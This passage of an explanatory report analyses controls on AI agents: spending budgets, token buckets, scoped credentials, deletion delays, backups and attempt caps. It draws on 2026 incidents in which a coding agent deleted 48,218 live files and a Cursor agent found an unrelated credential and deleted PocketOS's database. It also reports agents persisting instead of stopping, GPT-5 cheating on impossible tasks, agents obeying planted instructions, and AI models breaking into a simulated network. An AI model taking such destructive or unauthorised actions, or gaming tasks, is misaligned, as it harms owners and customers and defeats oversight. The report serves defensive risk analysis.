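A larger budget allows more of this work but is less safe. Fully using a $500,000 budget would lose about $240,000 on average. That is just under the tolerance, so a somewhat unlucky day would exceed it, as 33% of simulated runs did. A $125,000 budget still allowed 93% of routine orders, so a cautious company would mostly give up the extra orders that come during a rush.

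People can approve some of the refused orders. When they could approve up to 50 actions per period, the fleet completed 93% of its work after the rush but took on another $75,000 of exposure. The software records this exposure separately as a risk that someone accepted, and the researchers don't count it towards an overdraw. The promise to stay within the tolerance therefore covers only losses that nobody approved. A company that needs an absolute limit would have to cap the approvals too.

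In another test, one misbehaving workflow used up so much of the budget that a neighbouring workflow completed only 48% of its orders. Capping the first workflow at 60% of the budget raised that share to 89%. When an attacker spread a campaign over three periods, 72% of the attempted spending went through, because the budget reset at the start of each period.

### When the price is wrong

The accounts limit total charges, so they limit the actual loss only if the charges are high enough. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler deliberately introduced several kinds of pricing errors.

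| Fault | Runs that exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Charges are half what they should be | 32% |
| Attackers' transfers have the label "refundable" | 77% |
| Recovery falls from 75% to 25% during the rush | 59% |
| The same fall, with higher charges after 5 ticks | 39% |
| The same fall, with higher charges after 10 ticks | No better than leaving the charges alone |

Halving the charges has almost the same effect as doubling the budget, because the fleet can place twice as many orders before the account is empty. The company gets no warning, because the recorded total is still below $250,000. Charges that are too high are easier to notice. If they were four times the correct level, the fleet could execute only 5% of the value it proposed, and people would soon complain. It is therefore safer to start with high charges and lower them as evidence comes in.

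Mislabelling let colluding agents move $1.0 million instead of $459,000. The proposed software tries to prevent this by taking labels from a trusted register and treating any unknown action as the possible type that uses the most budget. But people write the register and can make mistakes. In one of Chen's tests, an agent sent a command to delete a database table through a general-purpose tool. The software classified it as a message to an outside party, reserved 230 units instead of 1,000, and let it run. Reading the command before deciding how many units to reserve solved the problem.

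A correct label can also become outdated. For example, an order is refundable only while the supplier is solvent and the return deadline hasn't passed.

The third failure is harder to fix because every label can be correct. Suppose all fifty agents buy the same material at its peak price, and the company later tries to resell it while everyone else is selling, so all the orders recover less than usual. If recovery averages 25%, the twelve orders worth $480,000 lose $360,000, although their charges total only $249,600. Not every run exceeded the tolerance, partly because orders from before the alert still recovered normally.

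Raising the charges during a rush helps only if the software detects the rush very quickly. Even with a five-tick delay, 39% of runs exceeded the tolerance, because the early orders had already gone through at the old charge. A company could instead charge every order as if recovery were going to be poor, but it would then refuse much more routine work.

Another weakness of the 95% rule is that it ignores rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $50,000 and otherwise costs nothing. The loss is zero in more than 95% of cases, so the charge is zero. The fleet could take 100 such actions without using any of its budget, and would lose $200,000 on average. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler mention an alternative called expected shortfall, which charges the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Here that would be $40,000 per action, so the budget would cover only six.

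### Evidence that agents act alike

Each "agent" in the purchasing simulation is a random process, not a language model, and the researchers chose how strongly the alert affects it. The results show what happens if agents react together, but not how often real agents do.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of agents, τ-bench and AgentDojo. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they examined 165 tasks that agents had attempted at least three times. Agents given the same task took the same kinds of external action, such as a refund or deletion, far more often than chance would explain. This is weak evidence about a purchasing fleet, because two agents asked to cancel the same order should do the same thing.

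The AgentDojo runs are more relevant. Agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction, and on average 84% took the same external action. The lowest share for any of the 35 instructions was 48%. Some newer models resist such attacks better. Muruaga cites a competition in which 13 frontier models complied with between 0.5% and 8.5% of attacks, so a fleet built on one of them might react less uniformly.

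Recoveries failing together caused 59% of runs to exceed the tolerance, but neither test measures whether this happens. Finding out would require records of what companies recovered after real mistakes.

Studies of trading and shopping agents give a mixed picture. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. After removing the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and true value, they found that the remaining behaviour was still correlated across models. If each agent's remaining behaviour has variance σ² and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the variance of the average across *N* agents is:

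(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as the fleet grows, but the second doesn't. With the study's values, the variance is 0.021 for one agent and about 0.010 for fifty. If the fifty agents were independent, it would be about 0.0004.

More capable models were more strongly correlated, and pairs from the same company were not significantly more alike than other pairs. Buying models from several companies may therefore help less than expected. The evidence is limited, though, because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models.

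Agents that act alike don't always cause harm. In a simulated market, models with accurate information kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. But when they all read the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

Agents can also copy each other. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), researchers asked 13 models for recommendations, with and without showing them what other agents had recommended. Seeing the others' choices moved every model away from its independent judgement. The shift was four to nine times as large as in an earlier experiment with people, although the tasks were too different for a precise comparison. Models that reason before answering generally shifted less.

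Shopping choices vary between models. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. But all three models tended to concentrate on a few products in some categories, and they never bought certain staplers.

Allouah and colleagues also found that an update switched Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference from products in the bottom row of the page to those in the top row. If a company had run fifty agents on that model, all of them would have changed on the same day. For this reason, *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends tracking total exposure across all agents that share a model supplier.

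In Nagaraj and Lee's mathematical model, a fault in a shared AI model creates a risk that adding more agents can't reduce. Dividing the fleet into separate groups makes it harder for a problem to spread between agents, but doesn't help if every agent has the fault from the start. Only preventing the harmful action or making the agents less dependent on the shared model lowers that risk.

### Pricing harm that has no market price

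Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest that a company may need separate budgets for money, lost data, downtime and legal risk. They didn't test this.

Chen's system measures all actions on one scale. In a test with recorded database tasks, deleting a table required a reserve of about 6,400 units. With a budget of 6,250, no run deleted a table and the average loss was $227. With a budget of 6,500, 53% of runs deleted one and the average loss rose to $947, close to the roughly $1,075 lost with no controls. An owner who raises the budget slightly to allow more routine edits could therefore also allow table deletion, the worst action on the list.

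Perhaps some actions should not be assigned a charge at all. Chen writes that reversing a commitment to a third party "cannot be priced at any budget". Yet the system does assign a charge to such commitments, and in recorded airline tasks it began to allow reservations when the budget reached 750 units. If an owner considers an action unacceptable at any budget, a ban is simpler and safer than a high charge.

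*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an earlier irreversibility budget, for military agents, that doesn't involve money. Each action gets a score from 0, for something fully reversible such as reading a database, to 1, for something that can't be undone. When an agent's total reaches its budget, it has to pause until a person authorises it to continue. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have budgets of 5 each and a combined budget of 25, so they can't all use their full budgets.

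The scores have a ceiling of 1, which makes them hard to add up sensibly. Sahoo's example of an action that scores 1 is transmitting a weapons release authorisation. An agent with that ability and a budget of 5 could do it five times before having to pause. The same budget would stop an agent after 50 minor actions that score 0.1 each. The surveillance drones may have no such ability, but then their safety comes mainly from the missing permission rather than the budget.

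### Damage scores and delegated shares

Muruaga scores each resource an agent can reach by how many people or systems damage to it would affect (40% of the weight), how hard the damage would be to reverse (40%), and how sensitive the data is (20%). A production database, which a company's live services depend on, gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 on these measures, for a weighted total of 0.88.

Each delegate also gets a lower ceiling, by default 70% of the ceiling of whoever gave it the task. If a user starts with a ceiling of 1.20, the user's agent gets 0.84 and a sub-agent gets about 0.59. The table shows what each could reach, assuming all have permission to use every resource and haven't used any of their allowance.

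| Resource | Score | User (1.20) | Agent (0.84) | Sub-agent (0.59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared team document | 0.40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's personal record | 0.72 | Yes | Yes | No |
| External email | 0.78 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Production database | 0.88 | Yes | No | No |

Muruaga proves that a delegate can never reach more than whoever delegated to it. Besides the shrinking permissions and budgets and the running total, the proof requires each resource to have the same score throughout the chain, but the scores don't have to be accurate. If someone gave the production database a score of 0.30, the sub-agent could reach it and the theorem would still hold, because the agent and the user could reach it too.

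The sample scores also work poorly when added into a running total. The production database counts for about as much as six calendar entries, although losing it could ruin the company. An agent that has to send two external emails needs a ceiling of at least 1.56, which is more than enough to let it reach the database. The owner would have to deny the agent access to the database, which would protect it whatever its score.

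If a user with a ceiling of 1.20 delegated to fifty purchasing agents in parallel, each would get 0.84, for a total of 42. Limiting that total would also require a shared account like the one in *The Irreversibility Budget*.

The company that deploys the agents sets the scores, using documents such as its data classifications and its analyses of what an outage would cost. Muruaga's 99 tests of delegation chains check that the software follows the rules, but they don't check whether the scores match real damage. Anyone who wants the agents to get more done has a reason to set low scores, since those lead to fewer refusals. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* recommends that the team responsible for a customer-service agent's performance shouldn't have sole control of its financial ceiling. Sahoo also divides the work, so that developers build the scoring, buyers verify it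 and commanders set the budget for each mission.

Even an independent team might mistakenly believe that the company has a working backup of the production database. It might then reasonably rate the difficulty of reversing a deletion at 0.1 instead of 0.9. The database's score would fall from 0.88 to 0.56, low enough for the sub-agent to access it. If the backup didn't work, the company could lose the database even though every check had passed.

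## Two deletions, one fast and one in a single call

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents deleted working data and copies meant to protect it. One agent deleted tens of thousands of files in under two minutes, and the other deleted a company's database with a single request. A rate limit that counted the right thing could have greatly reduced the loss of files, but a rate limit couldn't have saved the database.

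### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and other news reports repeated the story, but they all rely on that one post, which is no longer online. Nobody has independently confirmed the loss, according to Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026).

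The developer was working on software that analyses historical stock options data, and had told the agent to change only copies, not the originals. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the first ten of eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the developer's name for a test copy of the project.

An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The single command that started the agent's script did the damage, because the script followed the junctions into the original project and deleted the files it found there.

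The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, or about 540 a second. By the developer's count, 7,332 of the files belonged to the old mirror and were meant to be deleted. The other 48,218 were the live project.

The script also damaged the folder where Git, which tracks changes to files, kept the project's history. Git could still list the names of thousands of files but no longer had the contents needed to restore them. The developer had no other up-to-date copy. The agent then wrote, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something," but the script had already finished.

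### How a token bucket limits speed

The usual way to limit how fast a program acts is an algorithm called a token bucket. Its tokens are permits, not the fragments of text that model providers charge for. The bucket gains *r* permits per second, up to a maximum of *b*. Each action uses one permit, and when the bucket is empty, the next action waits or fails.

In any period of *t* seconds, an agent can use at most the *b* permits that were already in the bucket and the *rt* permits added since:

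maximum actions = *b* + *rt*

With a limiter that allowed a burst of 20 deletions and then one a second, the script could have deleted at most 20 + 103 = 123 files in 103 seconds. Deleting all 55,550 would have taken more than 15 hours.

The burst allowance lets an agent remove a few temporary files without waiting. The refill rate is harder to choose, because a slow one also delays legitimate work. Clearing the 7,332 files in the old mirror would have taken about two hours at one deletion a second. The developer would have had to allow about 122 deletions a second to finish in a minute, and the limiter would then have permitted up to 12,586 deletions in 103 seconds.

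### One command, thousands of deletions

The limit of 123 files holds only if the limiter counts deleted files. A limiter in an agent's program is more likely to count tool calls, and the agent needed only one to start its script. That call would have used one of the 20 permits, and the bucket would have been full again a second later. The script would still have made all 55,550 deletions.

The limiter would have to sit between the script and the disk, for example in the operating system, to count the files the script deletes. It would also have to count overwritten files, since a program can destroy a file's contents without deleting the file.

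Online services have the same problem when one request can cover many items. Langfuse, which stores records of what AI programs do, lets customers name several records in one deletion request and advises against including more than 30 to 50. An agent that followed this advice could still delete 500 records a minute under a limit of ten requests a minute.

For the mirror, a limit on where the script could delete files would have worked better than any limit on how many. The script was supposed to delete files only inside the mirror, so a separate program could have followed each link and blocked the deletion of any file stored elsewhere. This would have saved all 48,218 files without slowing the intended cleanup.

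Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files its commands can reach. Antipov points out that the built-in version doesn't work on Windows unless the user has installed WSL2, a Linux environment for Windows. Even a working sandbox would have helped only if the developer had set it to keep the agent from changing the original project.

### How long someone takes to respond

A rate limit slows the damage but doesn't end it, so the total loss depends on when someone stops the agent. If *T* is the time from the first harmful action until the agent stops, and each action does at most *k* dollars of harm, then:

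worst case = *k* × (*b* + *rT*)

The table uses the same limiter as before, with a burst of 20 and one deletion a second.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Most files lost |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 30 |
| 103 seconds | 123 |
| 10 minutes | 620 |
| 8 hours | 28,820 |

The response time includes noticing the problem, working out its cause and finding a way to stop it. Knight Capital's staff were at work when its router failed, and they still needed about 45 minutes to stop it. An agent that starts a job in the evening may run until morning before anyone notices a problem.

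An alert can shorten the response time, and it works much better with a rate limit. Suppose the developer had received an alert at the 100th deletion and taken five minutes to stop the script. The script would have finished long before then without a rate limit, but with the limiter it would have deleted about 300 more files, or about 400 in total. However, the developer expected the script to delete thousands of files, so an alert after 100 might have looked normal.

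A hard cap on total deletions works without anyone having to respond. A cap of 8,000 would have left room for the 7,332 intended deletions and then stopped the script. The developer could still have lost up to 8,000 live files, depending on the order in which the script went through the folders.

### Limits per minute and extra keys

Many online services limit how many requests a customer can send per minute or hour, mainly to keep their systems from being overloaded. These limits are often far too high to contain a mistake. Langfuse, according to an older version of its documentation, let customers send 1,000 to 20,000 batches of records a minute, depending on their plan.

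The total number of requests an agent can make also depends on whether the service counts them by key or by customer. If each key has its own token bucket, someone with *m* keys can make *m* × (*b* + *rt*) requests. AmpleLeads, a service for collecting sales contacts, allows 1,000 status checks an hour for each key, so an agent that found five keys could make 5,000 an hour. Stolen keys can also run up large bills, but extra keys weaken the rate limit even when requests are free.

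Langfuse avoids this by making all of an organisation's keys share one limit. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, similarly applies its limit to the whole account. Its support bot explained this in *CLI/API rate-limited on all commands after Trial→Hobby upgrade, new token, different networks* to a customer who had reached the limit and tried a new key. But even a limit that works properly can't prevent damage done by a single request, as another Railway customer discovered in April.

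### The request that deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding program running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of PocketOS's systems, when a credential didn't work.

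1. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database on Railway.
2. It searched for a credential that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the credential to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume.
4. Railway accepted the credential and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation.

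The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, which Railway stored with it. The most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause. Still, the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, which didn't show that the data was live. The agent also had instructions not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, but these didn't stop it from deleting a database.

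The outage lasted about 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer PocketOS customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still charging them.

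Sources give different dates for the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) dates Crane's post to Saturday, 25 April. In the post, Crane says the deletion happened the previous afternoon, which would be Friday, 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the incident under 27 April, while Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies that it happened on the Saturday.

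### How the data came back

PocketOS got all its data back, according to Abdelwahab, who works for Railway. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site in case a data centre fails. Customers can't see or restore these themselves.

Computing reports that the recovery came two days after the deletion. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he had connected with Crane. Most of the delay therefore came before the successful restoration began, even though Crane had publicly alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. For more than a day, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

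The final loss was much smaller than it first appeared, but PocketOS was lucky that its host had a copy it didn't know about. The rental companies still had a weekend of emergency work.

### Why no positive limit would have helped

Railway's *Public API* documentation now lists limits of 100 requests an hour for free accounts, and 1,000 or 10,000 an hour on its standard paid plans. The deletion needed one request. Even a limit of one deleted volume a year would have let it through, because a token bucket that permits any deletions permits the first one immediately.

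A spending cap or token budget wouldn't have helped either, because the request cost almost nothing. A limit on deletions would have blocked it only if set to zero, and a budget only if the deletion was priced above the agent's whole budget, either of which amounts to a ban.

Railway knew that its system allowed instant deletion. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that a deletion request from a program took effect immediately and permanently. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

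### Three remedies compared

| Remedy | Likely result for PocketOS | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A credential restricted to staging | Railway refuses the request | No protection when the agent's work requires access to live systems |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | PocketOS restores the volume | The data is gone if nobody notices in time |
| Daily backups stored elsewhere | PocketOS loses at most a day of bookings | The agent may be able to delete the backups too |

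Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker credential. Crane writes that every Railway credential had full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest option gave too much access.

Both are partly right. A Railway customer can restrict a credential to one workspace, or to one environment within a project, such as staging. A credential restricted to staging would have protected the live database. But Railway doesn't restrict credentials by type of action. In August, a customer wanted a read-only credential for an AI agent, and the answer in dimau's *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* was that Railway had none.

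PocketOS needed the credential to manage web domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, even the narrowest suitable credential would have covered the live environment and might still have let the agent delete the database. PocketOS needed a credential that could only change domains.

Railway encourages customers to connect agents through a service that uses short-lived credentials and never stores them in a file. The customer logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may access. If the customer also deletes old credentials, an agent would have no forgotten ones to find. Abdelwahab claims that the service's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but an agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use.

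The forum answer also recommends telling the agent to ask before it does anything destructive. That is worth doing, but PocketOS's agent had similar instructions.

Railway changed its system within days. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that a volume deleted by a program would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as was already the case when a person deleted one on the website. Railway also began to wait before deleting the volume's backups.

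Under a rate limit, the possible loss grows steadily until someone responds. With a delay, the owner loses all the data permanently only if nobody responds within 48 hours. Crane noticed within minutes, so a delay would have saved PocketOS's data and probably prevented most of the weekend's disruption. The database would still have been unavailable until someone restored it.

A company might not notice the loss of an archive it rarely opens. If an agent deleted one at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the data would be gone by 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returned to work. A longer delay would help, but the company would have to keep paying for storage, and it may sometimes need to erase personal data promptly.

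A delay also protects only against the actions it covers. In muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026), a customer accidentally replaced a database volume in May. According to the reply, the 48-hour period applied if the customer had deleted the old volume, but apparently not if they had wiped its contents. An agent could also delete every customer record inside a database and leave the volume in place. If the credential used for deletion can also cancel the delay, an agent trying to clear the storage may cancel it.

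**Separate backups.** Before the incident, Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In August, it still gave this warning and recommended logical dumps (exported copies of a database's contents) as protection against losing the volume. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a safer default for one of its storage services, which keeps backups separate from the volume so that customers can restore them after the volume is gone.

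An owner who keeps a separate copy can lose only the data added since the last backup. If PocketOS had made such a copy every night, it would have lost at most a day of bookings, rather than the three months missing from the backup it had. The developer who lost 48,218 files could have restored most of them from a recent copy on another computer.

Old backups also matter, because an agent can damage data without anyone noticing immediately. Railway keeps daily backups for six days and weekly ones for a month. If an agent corrupted some bookings and the company found out ten days later, it would have to restore a weekly backup made up to seven days before the damage.

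Storing a backup elsewhere isn't enough if the agent's credential works there too. Railway offers a recovery feature that keeps its data in separate storage, but turning the feature off deletes that storage. An agent with enough permissions might need only a few more requests to delete the backup. It is safer to keep at least one copy in an account the agent can't access.

Crane also wants companies to require confirmation for destructive actions and suggests making the user type the volume's name. That would slow down a person who clicked the wrong button, but an agent could type the name as easily as it sent the request. Crane's other suggestion, a confirmation by text message or email, is stronger if the agent can't read the owner's messages.

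### What a cap on attempts achieves

An agent often does something drastic after its normal approach has failed, as PocketOS's agent did when its credential didn't work. A cap on attempts makes it less likely that the agent will reach the point of drastic action. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives a formula for this effect.

In Bouke's model, each attempt can end the run in one of three ways. The agent completes the task, stops safely, or does something outside its permitted limits. If none of these happens, it tries again. When the chances are the same on every attempt, the probability of a harmful ending within *K* attempts is:

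(*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

Here *e* is the chance that an attempt ends in harm, and *h* is the chance that it ends the run in any of the three ways. The part in square brackets is the probability that the run has ended by attempt *K*, and *e* / *h* is the share of endings that are harmful.

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of completing the task, a 3% chance of a safe stop and a 2% chance of harm. Then *h*, the sum of these chances, is 10%, and one in five endings is harmful.

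| Most attempts allowed | Chance of harm | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 32.6% |
| 50 | 19.9% | 49.7% |
| No cap | 20.0% | 50.0% |

The chance of harm levels off at 20% because most runs end in some other way first. Lowering the cap from ten attempts to two cuts that chance from 13.0% to 3.8%. An owner willing to accept a 5% risk could allow two attempts but not three, because three would raise the risk to 5.4%.

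Lowering the cap doesn't change the severity of the harm. If the database is worth $100,000, a cap of two attempts reduces the expected loss from about $13,000 to $3,800, but if the agent deletes the database on its second attempt, the company still loses $100,000.

The cap also prevents useful work in the same proportion as harm, so the agent completes 2.5 tasks for each harmful ending at every cap in the table. A tighter cap makes harmful runs rarer mainly by stopping the agent sooner, so an owner who responds by starting more runs would lose much of the benefit.

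Running several agents can raise the risk again in the same way. If 20 agents each have two attempts and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − (1 − 0.038)^20, or about 54%. If the agents tend to fail together, the chance could be anywhere from 3.8% to 76% under Bouke's bounds.

A narrower credential can reduce the risk without this loss of useful work. Bouke splits *e* into the chance that the agent tries something forbidden and the chance that it succeeds. The example's 2% could come from an agent that tries something forbidden on 4% of attempts and succeeds half the time. If a narrower credential blocked 95% of these forbidden actions, *e* would fall to 0.2%. With a cap of ten attempts, the chance of harm would then be 1.4% instead of 13.0%. The chance of completing the task would rise slightly, to about 35%, because the agent could keep working after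 Railway or another service blocked a forbidden action.

These percentages are only illustrative, and real chances probably change during a run. An agent that has failed eight times may be more willing to try something drastic than one that has just started. It may also behave differently if it knows it is on its last attempt. Bouke therefore warns against using results measured under one cap to predict the risk under another. None of the 102 safety evaluations Bouke examined released all the data needed to estimate the model fully. In 79 of them, the results didn't distinguish agents that had run out of attempts from agents that had simply failed.

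Bouke also reviewed 22 incidents. According to the reports, the agent carried on in 13 of them instead of stopping or asking for help. In another, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times.

A working way to stop can make a large difference. In one test that Bouke cites, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. When it could flag a task for human review, it cheated on 9%. Bouke cautions that these figures don't show whether the model stopped sooner or became less inclined to cheat, but either would be an improvement.

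For an agent like PocketOS's, the owner could set the cap according to the kind of failure. Repeating a request after a timeout is usually harmless, so several attempts may be reasonable. A rejected credential often means the agent lacks permission, and PocketOS lost its database when its agent tried again with a different one. Software outside the model could pause the agent at the first rejection and prompt a person to decide what to do.

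## What a small compute budget can buy an attacker

PocketOS's agent damaged its own company's data, but a hijacked agent can also attack outsiders. Token budgets protect an owner against large bills. They might also protect outsiders, because attacks take computing power, but how much they help depends on what an attack costs. In 2026, AI agents broke into a simulated company network at a typical cost of $168, and found a serious weakness in a proposed cryptographic standard for about $100,000.

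### A company network for $168

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results from AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into without human help. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route for models to find.

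AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra had only twelve runs, so its true success rate under the same conditions could be as low as about 75%.

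Those conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated defences but no security team watching it. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no login details and no internet access, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The $168 therefore leaves out some of the cost of breaking in from outside, which AISI plans to test separately. In a real company, a security team would have had about 15 hours to notice the intruder.

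A $10,000 cap would have paid for 59 runs at the median cost of $168. Capping each run at $168 would have stopped about half of the twelve runs, but an attacker who could start again would on average need two attempts and spend at most $336. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so a cap of $40 per run would probably have stopped all twelve, and a five-hour time limit certainly would have. Either limit would fail if a new run could continue from the previous run's notes.

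The choice of model mattered far more than small changes in budget. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI says it might have succeeded with more time or tokens. An owner may therefore limit the danger more by giving an agent a weaker model than by halving a strong model's budget.

### How success changes with the token budget

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests by AISI and Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks, so a cap at that level would have prevented those successes.

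The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds 5.4 percentage points. The two middle rows of the table are calculated from this rate.

| Token cap per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
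| 2 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 17% |
| 25 million | 25% |
| 50 million | 30% |

Halving the largest budget lowers the success rate by only about five percentage points. Lowering the rate to 5% requires cutting the budget by 96%, which would also stop a lot of ordinary work, since a 50-step run can use more than 2 million tokens.

A cap on each attempt is also weaker than the table suggests if the agent can try again. Twenty-five attempts of 2 million tokens each use the same total as one attempt of 50 million. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 25 succeeded would be 72%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a 5% average can come from some tasks that the model nearly always solves and many that it never does. Repeating short attempts helps when success depends on luck, but not when the task needs one long run.

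In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks outside cybersecurity. Splitting a budget among several attempts helped least on tasks where the agent has to keep working in a computer system that its own actions change. Network attacks are tasks of this kind, so the result is some evidence that a cap on each run would hinder an attacker even if restarts were free.

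The same study examined budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than published tests usually allow. Larger budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, but helped less on some other benchmarks. On tasks where extra tokens don't help, the model either succeeds early or not at all, so a generous cap blocks very little.

Newer models usually achieved more with large budgets than older ones did. A cap that looks safe in tests of this year's model may therefore be too high for next year's. It could also look safe only because the testers used a small budget. AISI recommends testing at several budgets and reporting the results as a curve.

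Most of this evidence comes from tasks where the model got feedback from software on whether it had succeeded. A real attacker doesn't always get such clear feedback, so extra tokens might help less. AISI also cautions that its samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. A company might set a monthly cap of thousands of dollars to avoid a ruinous bill, but that cap would have no effect on attacks this cheap.

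### A hundred thousand dollars for HAWK

Some harmful work is still expensive enough for an ordinary spending cap to stop it. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size.

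The attack reduces the estimated work of recovering the smallest type of HAWK key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of model usage, roughly 600 times the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy. A $10,000 cap would have stopped the work after a tenth of that spending.

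A second discovery, a faster attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, also cost about $100,000 and took the model a billion output tokens.

These two cases are the best evidence that a compute cap can limit what an agent can do. But $100,000 is what Anthropic happened to spend, and nobody knows the minimum needed. One of the agents working on HAWK dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work, so with different luck the search might have cost much less or found nothing.

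Besides the compute, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES result was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because Anthropic could run it. An attacker whose agent proposes ten plausible but wrong attacks may be limited by a lack of expertise rather than a lack of tokens, and a compute cap doesn't change that.

A cap limits only the work of discovering a flaw. Once someone publishes the flaw, other people can exploit it without paying for the search. By contrast, an agent attacking networks may have to repeat much of the work for each new target.

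### Attackers who set their own budget

An owner's cap limits the owner's agents, including hijacked ones, but not an attacker who opens their own account and decides how much to spend.

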